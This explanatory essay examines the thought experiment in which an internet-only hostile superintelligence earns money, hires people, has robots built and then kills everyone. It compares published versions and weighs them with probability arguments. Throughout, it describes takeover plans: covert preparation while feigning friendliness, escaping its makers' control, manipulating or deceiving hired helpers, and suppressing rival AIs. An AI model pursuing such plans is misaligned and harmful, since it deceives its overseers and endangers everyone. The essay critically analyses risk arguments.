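# Could an AI with only an internet connection cause human extinction? The thought experiment of hired humans and robots

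## The scenario step by step, and its main versions

The thought experiment of hired humans and robots is a reply to the common objection that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot hurt anyone because software has no body. It describes an AI far more capable than any person that can act on the world only through the internet. The AI aims to kill every human. It earns money online, pays people for physical work, and has them build robots. Once the robots can manage without human help, the AI kills everyone. Writers on AI risk have told versions of this story since at least 2006, and the versions differ in how much new technology they require, who helps the AI, and whether anyone notices.

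The objection has some force, because killing is a physical act and a program can only send signals. Scott Alexander (2016), in *Superintelligence FAQ*, gives the layperson's version, in which the AI is "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also takes the objection seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he compares very capable AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if for some reason it chose to. He then calls the AI's lack of a body the best possible counterargument.

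### The six steps

In its plainest form the scenario runs as follows.

1. Internet access. The AI runs on computers with a network connection. It can read, send messages, write programs, and buy and sell.
2. Money. It earns money online, as a remote worker, a trader or a software company might, or it steals some.
3. Hired people. It pays people to do what it cannot do itself, such as signing a lease, taking a delivery or assembling a machine. They need not know that their employer is an AI.
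4. Robots. The hired workers build the first robots, and those robots help to build more. This is the bootstrapping of robotics.
5. Self-sufficiency. The machines reach the point where they can maintain their own power, chips, parts and repairs without human work.
6. Extinction. The AI kills everyone.

The order of the steps matters because an AI depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and at first people run all of them. If it killed everyone while hired people still kept the power on, it would not outlast them for long. The robots in the scenario therefore serve mainly as a replacement workforce and only secondarily as possible weapons.

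The thought experiment assumes from the start that the AI exists, that nobody controls it, and that it is hostile. If the scenario works, it supports the claim that such an AI's lack of a body would not save us. How likely anyone is to build such an AI is a separate question.

A "purely virtual" AI has no body or machinery of its own and can act only through computers and networks. For example, a program on a rented server might be able to email a warehouse but not lift a box in it. A "superintelligence" is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A system that outdid the best engineers, traders, lawyers and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

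"Hostile" means aiming to cause human deaths, whether as an end or as a means. An AI that tried to kill farmers because it needed their land for power plants would be hostile in this sense, even if it bore them no ill will.

"Disempowerment" is the lasting loss of human control over the future, which people could survive. Lions are in roughly that position now, since they still exist but humans decide where they live. "Extinction" is the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that left a few hundred people alive on a remote island would not count.

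### Acting through other people

Dictators seldom kill people themselves. They give orders, and soldiers, policemen and clerks carry them out. Alexander's example is Hitler, who took over a continent through oratory and a grasp of other people's prejudices. He treats Hitler as a lower bound on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) addresses the same objection on a page called *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, which compares AIs to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Amodei points out that people already do plenty of things on behalf of others they have never met.

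This answers the literal objection, because the person who physically carries out the harm need not be whoever planned it. But the comparison supports the scenario less than it may seem to. Hitler's followers knew whom they were following, and many expected to gain by it. A jailed crime boss has associates outside who have known him for years and have reason to fear him. An AI that starts with an internet connection can influence people only through what it can earn and write.

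Every dictator has needed living people to carry out orders, so none could kill everyone and go on ruling. The analogy with dictators therefore doesn't extend to human extinction, which is why the scenario needs robots, or something else that can do the same job.

Alexander's other example is closer to the purely virtual case. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin, posted a design to an internet forum, kept a store of the currency, and became a multibillionaire. Nakamoto is presumably human, but did this without any known in-person activity. The example is relevant only to the money step, since someone who can get rich online may not be able to direct a workforce in secret.

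A harder form of the objection concerns numbers. Humans dominate lions, but a single human among a pack of lions, with no materials to make tools from, would soon die. Perhaps a lone superintelligence would be in the same position among us. Alexander answers that the AI, unlike the human among the lions, would have an entire civilization around it, with people to persuade and machines to use. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) imagines a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who try to bring down our civilization using only the internet. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about them, and so should worry about a similar number of AIs. The comparison helps isolate the effect of lacking a body here, because nobody doubts that the people on the other planet are intelligent or can form plans.

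### How much new technology the AI needs

The scenario has many versions, and it is hard to say who came up with it first. Karnofsky calls his own point unoriginal. Alexander loosely adapted the explanations in the FAQ from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Karnofsky draws on the same book for what he calls the standard argument. Because several versions share a source, their number is weak evidence that the scenario is sound. Comparing them is more useful for seeing which assumptions a writer can drop and still reach the same conclusion. The versions differ most in the technology they assume.

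Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (draft dated 31 August 2006), describes a version at one extreme. The AI thinks a million times faster than a person. It solves protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, and uses the answer to obtain simple machinery made of protein. It then uses that machinery to build molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky guesses that this would take about a week, which at that speed gives the AI more than 19,000 years to think.

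The AI seeks what Yudkowsky calls "rapid infrastructure", a means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Nanotechnology suits this purpose because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. An AI that has it doesn't need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. Hired people play almost no part, except perhaps as couriers. The middle of the six-step scenario, with its paid workers and robot factories, shrinks to a few days. Yudkowsky presents the sequence as one he happened to think of, and says that a mind with thousands of years to spend would probably find a better one.

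In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also favours very small machinery that copies itself ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence). As evidence that physics permits such machinery, MIRI points to algae, which can be regarded as solar-powered factories that build more of themselves and double their numbers in less than a day. Algae show that self-copying machinery is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could quickly design a new kind and get it made.

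Bostrom's version is broader. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI bent on control:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategy
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity, meaning the ability to make money

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with a few superpowers might acquire the others, for instance by using its research skill to develop social skills. The hired-humans scenario depends mostly on money-making and manipulation, and needs technology research mainly for the robots.

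Readers who think nanotechnology is a fantasy can dismiss any story that depends on it, so later writers have removed such technology from the scenario. Karnofsky leaves out superintelligence too, and supposes AIs that can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing humans at everything. His example is a system that has mastered language but not robotics, which could still form emotional bonds with people in conversation and pay or influence them to act for it.

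A ten-step plan that went around in 2023 as a series of Twitter polls, with one poll for each step, goes furthest in this direction. The AI in it is smarter and much faster than humans and can copy itself if it has the computing power. But it cannot improve its own design, and it gets no nanotechnology, synthetic biology, new chip designs or mind control. Ordinary human research continues, and the AI may profit from it. Whatever the AI does has to be something a person could have thought of and can understand. In paraphrase, the steps are these:

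1. Gather resources, including a lot of money.
2. Get people to do what it wants, in exchange for money or otherwise.
3. Use them to get things done in the world.
4. Prevent any other superintelligence from coming into existence.
5. Accumulate more power.
6. Repeat the earlier steps as necessary.
7. Survive discovery, because people who notice do not shut down the internet and ban computers.
8. Have its human supporters take control.
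9. Do whatever it wants, including automating infrastructure.
10. Kill everyone.

The plan is restricted because, if a dull plan would succeed, an AI with better technology would succeed more easily. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't show that the dull plan would work, and each restriction makes the plan depend more on the remaining steps. The ten steps cover politics in much more detail than the six-step statement does, and robots in less, with only a passing mention near the end. They also include two obstacles that the shorter statement leaves out: other AIs, and the people who would try to stop this one. The plan's author considers preventing rivals the most important step, because a second superintelligence could fight back.

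Alexander's FAQ describes another route, which needs no laboratory and hardly any hired workers. The AI spreads across the world's computers, uses that control to force humans to bargain, and asks for enough resources to set up an industrial base. People then build the machinery under duress, so the AI doesn't need to earn money to pay them. This version depends on a single feat of hacking that no one could undo in time, whereas an AI that hires people can add workers gradually and recover from a setback.

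### Who helps, and what they know

Human helpers appear in nearly every version, and the fullest account of them is a story in which humans are also in charge. *The Last Invention of Man* (Max Tegmark, 2017), an excerpt from the book *Life 3.0*, tells of the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company that secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet. It can only pass messages and documents to a computer they control, so it is even more confined than the AI of the six steps.

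The Omegas begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. Prometheus writes programs that do the jobs, and every dollar the team spends on computing earns more than two. Their money doubles every eight hours until they are earning about $1 million a day and run short of jobs. They move on to animated films and series, which earn $10 million a day within a month of launch and over $100 million a day after three months.

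The Omegas then hire engineers to build data centres around the world from Prometheus's blueprints, and the staff believe they are running ordinary commercial cloud computing. They also hire scientists in several places, who receive research reports that Prometheus wrote and think colleagues at another site wrote them. Within two years these teams have produced better computer hardware than any before. New robotics firms appear, all controlled by the Omegas through chains of intermediaries, and over the following years their robots replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, construction and farming.

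Money, hired people and robots come in the same order in Tegmark's story as in the six steps. But the story supports the purely virtual scenario less than this resemblance suggests, because people do much of what the AI would have to do alone. The Omegas open thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts in false names months in advance. They also set up the shell companies, buy the advertising and recruit the first employees, because they have decided not to trust Prometheus with those tasks. They refuse to build robotic construction facilities that Prometheus could control directly, for fear that it would break out. Prometheus has the ideas but relies on the Omegas' legal identities, bank accounts and faces, which an AI without such helpers would have to buy, fake or borrow.

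Tegmark's employees do skilled work for years without knowing whom it serves, and other writers also rely on unwitting workers, though on a smaller scale. MIRI observes that manipulating people can be as simple as paying someone online to do a task without mentioning its significance or the AI. Bengio expects that organized crime would carry out well-paid tasks without even knowing that an AI was paying. To explain how AIs without bodies could act in the physical world, Amodei mostly discusses robots. He says the AIs could take control of existing ones, such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of their own. A footnote adds that they could also manipulate, "or simply pay", large numbers of people to do what they want in the physical world.

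The human helpers know more in Karnofsky's version, where the AIs recruit them through deception, blackmail and threats, but also through honest promises, such as that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their friends better. The AIs give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. In return, the allies rent servers and buy property where the AIs can set up a "headquarters", a place to run computers and factories without being shut down. A human owns the property on paper, which makes it hard for the authorities to see what is going on.

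Yudkowsky and Soares add people who help simply because they are asked. When OpenAI retired the model ChatGPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to recruit them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence might need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. That version is similar to the 2008 chapter, with new biology in place of the robot workforce.

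Helpers who don't know about the plan are plentiful and cheap to hire, but they can only do jobs that look innocent on their own. Those who know what they are part of can do more, but they can also go to the police. A plan that hires at scale would presumably use mostly people who don't know about it, and would depend heavily on how the AI divides up the work.

### In secret or in the open

*Superintelligence 8* lists four phases in Bostrom's takeover scenario. In the first, human researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful in improving itself. In the second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities rise sharply. In the third, covert preparation, it settles on a plan that can survive setbacks, pretends to be friendly, and escapes its makers' control if it is not already free. In the fourth, overt implementation, it acts openly. The earning,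 hiring and robot-building in the six steps would mostly belong to covert preparation.

MIRI also expects covert action, reasoning that a superintelligence would not want to alarm anyone until it was confident of winning. Karnofsky's AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, like a population before a revolution. In this version, people might see that the AIs at a headquarters were gathering resources and doing some unethical things, but still be unsure how serious it was. By then, attacking the headquarters might look too dangerous, as attacking many small countries does today.

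The ten-step plan can work without secrecy. In that scenario, people know a superintelligence is loose and hiring, and they argue about it without agreeing to shut it down. Yudkowsky's 2008 version hardly needs secrecy either, because it takes only a week, which is too short for anyone to respond. The AI's need for secrecy therefore depends mostly on how long it needs human workers. A plan that employs thousands of people for years to build up a robot industry must either stay hidden that whole time or be able to succeed even if people discover it.

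### One AI or hundreds of millions

The six steps speak of "the AI" as if there were one. Karnofsky's version has a population, and he gives an estimate of its size, using a framework from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training an AI (developing it in the first place) takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Whoever trains the first human-level system therefore owns enough computing power to run a great many copies:

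number of copies, each running for a year ≈ computing power used in training ÷ computing power one copy uses in a year

Assuming such a system arrives around 2036, Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their numbers could grow into the billions.

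The result is only as reliable as the two quantities in the division, and both were projections about a system nobody had built. The point about hiring would still hold if the figure were far lower, because a few million tireless office workers could manage a very large hired workforce.

Amodei reaches a similar scale by a different calculation. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world may slow them down. At those speeds, one million copies would do the mental work of 10 to 100 million people, and Amodei's illustration uses a country of 50 million. In the ten-step plan, even a single copy would be fast enough to act as hundreds or thousands of copies of the boss, each overseeing a different part of an otherwise human organization.

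A scenario with a population of AIs assumes that the copies work together, and Karnofsky explicitly has them coordinate against humans. If they didn't, some of them might side with us. A scenario with one AI doesn't need this assumption, but it does need a reason why no second AI gets in the way.

| Version | New technology | Human helpers | Secrecy | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Molecular nanotechnology | Few, and briefly | Speed makes it unimportant | One that gets there first |
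| Bostrom, 2014, in *Superintelligence 8* | Whatever the AI invents | People it manipulates | Covert, then open | One |
| Alexander, 2016 | None beyond the AI itself | People who bargain under threat | Open once it controls the computers | One, spread over many machines |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Many inventions, which people build | Directors who know, employees who do not | Hidden for years | One, in confinement |
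| Karnofsky, 2022 | Human-level research | Recruited allies | Partial | Several hundred million copies |
| Bengio, 2023 | None required | People it pays or influences | Paymaster may be hidden | Not specified |
| Ten-step plan, 2023 | None allowed | Hired people and supporters | Optional | One and its copies, no rivals |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Robots or biology | Paid, tricked, threatened or simply asked | Not specified | Not specified |
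| Amodei, 2026 | Better robots | Paid or manipulated | Not specified | Millions of copies |

### Control or extinction

Not all of these versions end with everyone dead. In Tegmark's, a single organization ends up running the planet, most people's lives improve, and the Omegas, who are human, still give the orders. Amodei writes of AIs taking over the world, by military means or through influence, and imposing their will on it. Karnofsky defines "defeat" as the outcome in which humans could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and enslavement and containment are forms of disempowerment. Alexander's comparison with lions also describes a species that has lost control but still exists.

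In the ten-step plan, the AI is assumed to have the goal of killing everyone. In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the AI doesn't need to hate people to kill them, because it rearranges matter to suit its own goal and people are made of matter. Bostrom's AI might kill people at the start of its open phase to remove opposition. That would be too early for a plan based on hired labour, unless the AI already had machines that could keep its computers running.

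## What the thought experiment is meant to show, and why it is not a forecast

The versions of the scenario differ in their technology, their helpers and their endings, but the people who tell them are mostly making the same short argument:

1. Suppose that a superintelligence exists, that it is hostile, that nobody controls it, and that it can act only through the internet.
2. People can describe at least one workable route from there to human extinction: earn money, hire workers, have them build robots, and kill everyone once the robots can manage alone.
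3. A mind more capable than any human would find that route or a better one.
4. So the AI's lack of a body would not protect us.

The storyteller takes the opening supposition as given in order to examine something else. A more capable mind can think of whatever people can think of, and extra options can't make the best option worse, so the AI's best plan should be at least as good as ours. But if ours has a 1 per cent chance of working, it follows only that the AI's has at least a 1 per cent chance.

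The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a plan is "workable", and that depends on facts about things like wages, factories and police forces. Intelligence doesn't remove every obstacle. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that the physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever and still had to build a huge, expensive particle accelerator.

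If the premises hold, they show that having no body is a handicap an AI could overcome, which is a weaker claim than saying it makes no difference. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky concedes that people could make things harder for hostile AIs by unplugging the servers, but he doesn't think we should count on it.

### A conditional claim and a probability

The argument has the form "if A, then B", and such a claim can be true when A is very unlikely. Written as a product, the chance of extinction by this route is:

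chance that someone builds such a system × chance that it is hostile and uncontrolled, if built × chance that it succeeds, if hostile and uncontrolled

The thought experiment bears only on the chance of success. An exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's book illustrates how much difference this makes. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance of extinction or radical disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply that goes through the five estimates behind this figure:

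- a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds an AI able to seize power
- a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training makes such an AI safe enough
- a 70 per cent chance that better methods succeed if ordinary training fails
- a 60 per cent chance that the AI gives itself away early and people shut it down
- a 20 per cent chance that even a superintelligence could not defeat humanity

Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.026. The thought experiment starts with a superintelligence that is already loose, so it bears only on the last estimate, which the blogger puts as high as 0.8. The blogger counts disempowerment as defeat, so the figure for extinction alone might be lower. A reader can accept nearly everything in the thought experiment and still expect humanity to survive. The blogger nevertheless calls a 2.6 per cent risk insane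 and wants the world to do much more about it.

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also a conditional, and Harms complains that critics treat it as a statement of confidence. But the book assumes much less than the thought experiment does. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that an AI built with modern methods would turn out hostile, whereas the thought experiment assumes it. So even a perfect defence of the thought experiment would leave their main claim unproved.

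Karnofsky separates whether AIs would attack from whether they would win more strictly than most. He asks readers to grant that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow us, and asks only whether the AIs would win. He still thinks that anyone who answers yes should worry before hearing why an AI might attack, because very few things could end civilization if they tried. This is a fair argument for caution, but not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

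A forecast states what will happen and roughly when, so that people can check it later. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is much closer to a forecast than the hired-humans scenario is. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe it as an attempted prediction of the next few years, with a decision near the end of 2027 on which human survival may depend. They also put dates in their own stories, but they offer the stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid. The hired-humans scenario usually has no dates, so nobody could check by a given year whether it was right.

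Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against confusing scenarios like this one with established forecasts. They break the path to extinction into steps, such as a hazard spreading, an intervention failing and humanity never recovering, and insist that each step needs its own argument. By that standard, the thought experiment is a list of things to investigate.

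### Why the plan is so plain

Critics of AI risk often ask for a concrete story. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said there were too many gaps for him to fill in between training a new language model and everyone dying. The economics writer Noah Smith saw no plausible way for language models to end humanity. Nielsen recalls an AI investor complaining that the "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy to answer this sort of question. They also hope that published stories will make it less awkward for people in policy debates to bring up the subject.

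The ten-step plan uses no new science, so such critics can't complain that it relies on magic. But its author was not entirely happy with the result, because a reader who hears a modest plan may conclude that the AI has nothing better. People then imagine a few survivors in a bunker outwitting the machine, as in a film about underdogs, even though the premise is an AI that has already considered that possibility. The author thinks that the more closely a story matches people's sense of what is realistic, the further it gets from what a superintelligence would do. The author even wonders whether the exercise was somewhat dishonest, since a real conflict would go much worse for us.

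This worry is reasonable if the author is right about what a superintelligence could do, but plain wording can also mislead in the other direction, by making a step sound ordinary when nobody has explained how to do it. "Stop other superintelligences from existing" is one short line in a list of ten, but it may be harder than the other nine put together, and the author admits to having more or less sneaked it in.

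A plan that people could carry out also raises the question of why nobody has. Some who discussed the ten steps argued that if humans don't gain power this way, an AI couldn't either. The author replies that ambitious people lack skill, time and reliable partners, and fear failure, while an AI could work much faster and coordinate with its own copies. The author adds that people do sometimes take over countries, but still finds it puzzling that humans don't exploit the world's weaknesses more often. One reader replied that a theory which can't explain this is missing something central. The theory may be leaving out whatever protects us now, and we can't tell whether that protection would work against an AI.

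### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen believes that superintelligence poses a risk of extinction, but he thinks the arguments on both sides are weak because the subject is difficult. He describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that would hold whether the danger was real or imaginary.

Paradoxically, the best argument that a danger exists may help to create it. A detailed and convincing path to extinction would persuade sceptics, but it would also be a set of instructions. Nielsen gives the example of a cheap recipe for an antimatter bomb. Publishing a working recipe would show that the danger was real and endanger everyone, so he thinks we should be glad that arguments about extinction are vague, even though this annoys critics.

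A strong enough warning of disaster also changes what people do, so the prediction can turn out false because people believed it. If someone around 1940 had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, people would have been much less likely to build them. Nielsen also attributes some of the growth in renewable energy, which he puts at about 15 per cent a year, to fears about the climate.

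Any path to extinction that we can describe in detail is one that doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. Novelists have a similar problem with characters much cleverer than themselves, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future". We do know a few things about what a superintelligence would be like, such as that it would still have to obey the laws of physics.

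The hired-humans scenario avoids some of these difficulties. Earning money, hiring people and building robots are ordinary business, so a writer can discuss them without revealing much that is dangerous, and can leave the killing vague. A conditional claim also stays true if people act on the warning, just as a bridge's weight limit is still correct if every lorry turns back. The limit on intelligence remains, and the ten-step plan accepts it openly because its author wanted a plan that people could understand.

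The paradoxes are also a problem for sceptics. It would be reasonable to object to a warning of a meteor strike or a natural pandemic if it came without a concrete scenario. Nielsen argues that missing detail means less in the case of AI, because people have good reasons not to supply it. That seems right, but someone with a mistaken theory could make the same excuse, and explaining why the evidence is thin does not make it stronger.

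*Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out, premise by premise, an objection from the technology investor Marc Andreessen. He holds that claims about AI destroying humanity are speculation and not science, because they have no testable hypotheses. He also thinks they are contradictory, because the AI is supposed to be clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it off course. This second objection doesn't apply to the hired-humans scenario, in which the AI is assumed to be hostile and is not malfunctioning.

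The complaint about testing is harder to answer, because no one could safely test the whole scenario. People can test parts of it, such as whether an AI can earn a living online or how far a factory can run without staff. Sienicki and Sienicki favour this kind of work, but they add that evidence for one step, such as an AI making a profit, doesn't automatically support the rest.

### Rejecting the story and the danger together

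By 2025 Nielsen had come to think that stories about AI escaping human control can do harm. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that many people are so used to controlling their technology that they find these stories hard to believe, and so dismiss the risk of extinction too. He considers this a mistake because he thinks the basic problem is the power that superintelligence would bring, whoever holds it. In 2023 he had made the related point that if a hostile AI could use some ability to take over the world, a person with an obedient AI could probably use it to do great damage.

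Nielsen's example starts with a doomsday cult that asks an AI for help with a weapon. He says the scenario is not meant to convince anyone, and uses it to work through objections and replies. That is also a good way to use the scenario of hired humans and robots. A reader who can't accept that a machine would want us dead could instead imagine a dictator whose AI manages the workers and the robot factories, and most of the practical questions would be the same.

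Other writers describe risks that don't require a single decisive takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how smaller disruptions from AI could build up, weakening institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways AI could kill everyone, or nearly everyone, by who intends it: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. The hired-humans scenario belongs only to the last group, so refuting it would not rule out the other four.

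None of this makes the other dangers likely. Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand for both human extinction and disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species. The thought experiment is only about extinction, which is much harder to establish. Nielsen traces much of the disagreement to how readily people trust simple models. He compares the subject to climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists such as Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions from different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

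### Why detail persuades

Critics who ask for a detailed story of how an AI could kill everyone should find that story less convincing than the general claim. "An AI kills everyone" covers every way it might happen, including "an AI kills everyone after hiring people to build robots", so the detailed version can't be more probable (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). People often judge the detailed version more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

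The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested it on predictions in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent for the flood alone and 3.1 per cent for the flood caused by an earthquake, although an earthquake is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

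Professionals made the same mistake when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts. One group gave an average chance of 0.14 per cent that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also break off, and gave 0.47 per cent, more than three times as much. The invasion made the break more believable by giving it a cause.

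In the hired-humans scenario, each step leads to the next. The AI uses money to hire workers, the workers build robots, and the robots let the AI do without us. This makes the story easy to follow and probably makes it seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman mention another bias. People tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed, which takes a series of likely steps, and underestimate the chance that it will fail, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways. A bank might freeze an account, a foreman might get curious, or a shipment of motors might be late. A good story about an AI taking over the world would leave these out, but any of them could make the plan fail.

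However, Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and for establishing that an outcome is feasible, though they can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating its probability. On that view, the thought experiment is a legitimate way to ask whether a purely virtual AI could cause extinction, but a poor way to decide how worried to be. Critics can also reasonably ask for a story, because if nobody could think of even one feasible route, that would count somewhat against the danger. A single good route removes that particular reason for doubt.

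### Multiplying the steps

A natural response to a long story is to count its steps. If a plan has ten steps that must all work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power). It is more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each step is likely to work.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others. In the hired-humans scenario they probably aren't independent, because an AI that can earn a fortune and run a secret workforce is likely to be good at managing a robot factory too. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI is as capable as the scenario requires, and that a capable AI succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time while a less capable one succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Each step still has a 90 per cent chance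 of success, but the chance of all ten succeeding is now about 81 per cent. If a capable AI always succeeded and a less capable one always failed, it would be 90 per cent.

Defenders of the scenario argue that hiring workers is only one route, and the AI needs only one that works. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is again 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. But the routes may also share a cause. If they all depend on the AI being extraordinarily capable, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and having many routes will raise the chance of success much less than this calculation suggests.

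| How far the outcomes depend on one shared cause | Ten steps at 90%, all needed | Ten routes at 10%, one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 35% | 65% |
| Mostly | 81% | 19% |
| Entirely | 90% | 10% |

If success at each step depends on a shared cause, a single long plan is more likely to work than if the steps were independent, but it is less likely that at least one of many alternative plans will work. Someone who argues that the steps succeed or fail together because they all depend on intelligence therefore can't treat ten alternative routes as independent chances.

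Yudkowsky has warned against both overestimating and underestimating the probability of a detailed scenario. His essay *Conjunction Fallacy* uses the diplomatic-relations result to caution readers about futurists who add many details to their predictions. In a later Facebook post, he criticised the "multiple-stage fallacy", his name for making an event look improbable by dividing it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50 per cent chance at each. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

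Yudkowsky blames three habits. First, when people imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, they don't revise their picture of the world enough. An AI that had already built a profitable company and a loyal workforce in secret would be a very different opponent from the one we first pictured, so we should raise our estimate of the chance that it could build a robot factory. Second, people overlook other ways of reaching the same end. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely.

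Not everyone agrees that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky had ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cronyics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his figures already took the earlier stages into account and that he knew of only one likely path. He wanted more examples before anyone called the method a trap. Someone else in the discussion reported that the best forecasters in a large prediction project used the method all the time. Tversky and Kahneman's results also give it some support. In a question about heart attacks and age, 65 per cent of one group rated being older and having had a heart attack as more common than having had a heart attack. When another group first estimated the share of older men, the error rate fell to 31 per cent.

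Splitting an event into parts can also make it look too likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 per cent sounds reasonable for a year like 2093. Multiplied together, those chances imply a 63 per cent chance of extinction over the century. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* makes the general point that a sceptic can lower an estimate by adding steps and an advocate can raise it by adding routes. For this scenario, the arithmetic is mainly useful for finding which step someone doubts and whether the same doubt applies to the others.

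### The 2023 Twitter poll

Readers voted on the ten-step plan in a poll thread that its author set up to find this out. They were to take the hostile superintelligence as given and judge each step in turn, assuming that the earlier steps had worked. They could say that the step would work (a chance above 90 per cent), that it probably would (above 50 per cent), or that it probably wouldn't, or they could see the results without voting. A final question covered the plan as a whole.

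Most of the doubt that could be traced to a single step concerned rival AIs. Some 43.7 per cent of voters thought the AI would probably succeed in stopping other superintelligences from existing, and 48.6 per cent thought it wouldn't. For the whole plan of ten steps, 34.1 per cent thought it would probably succeed and 49.1 per cent thought it wouldn't. The remaining voters presumably just wanted to see the results. Without them, the share who thought the AI would probably succeed was about 47 per cent for the step about rivals and about 41 per cent for the whole plan.

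That is a small drop, given that nine other steps also had to work. If people had multiplied their estimates, far fewer should have backed the plan. Someone who gave each of the ten steps a 70 per cent chance would have answered "probably" every time, but should have given the whole plan about a 3 per cent chance. The author concluded that the answers were highly correlated, with mostly the same 30 per cent or so of respondents rejecting each of the last five steps. At the final step, when the AI controlled the future and had automated all the infrastructure it needed, about a third of respondents still expected humans to survive.

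The author's explanation is that many people never judged the steps separately. They applied their general view of what an AI could do to every question, including the ones that told them to assume the AI had already succeeded. Arguing over details would then mostly waste time unless the details changed someone's general view. This is plausible, and it might explain why debates about the scenario so often go in circles. But correlated answers are evidence about the people who gave them, and no poll can settle whether the steps themselves depend on a shared cause.

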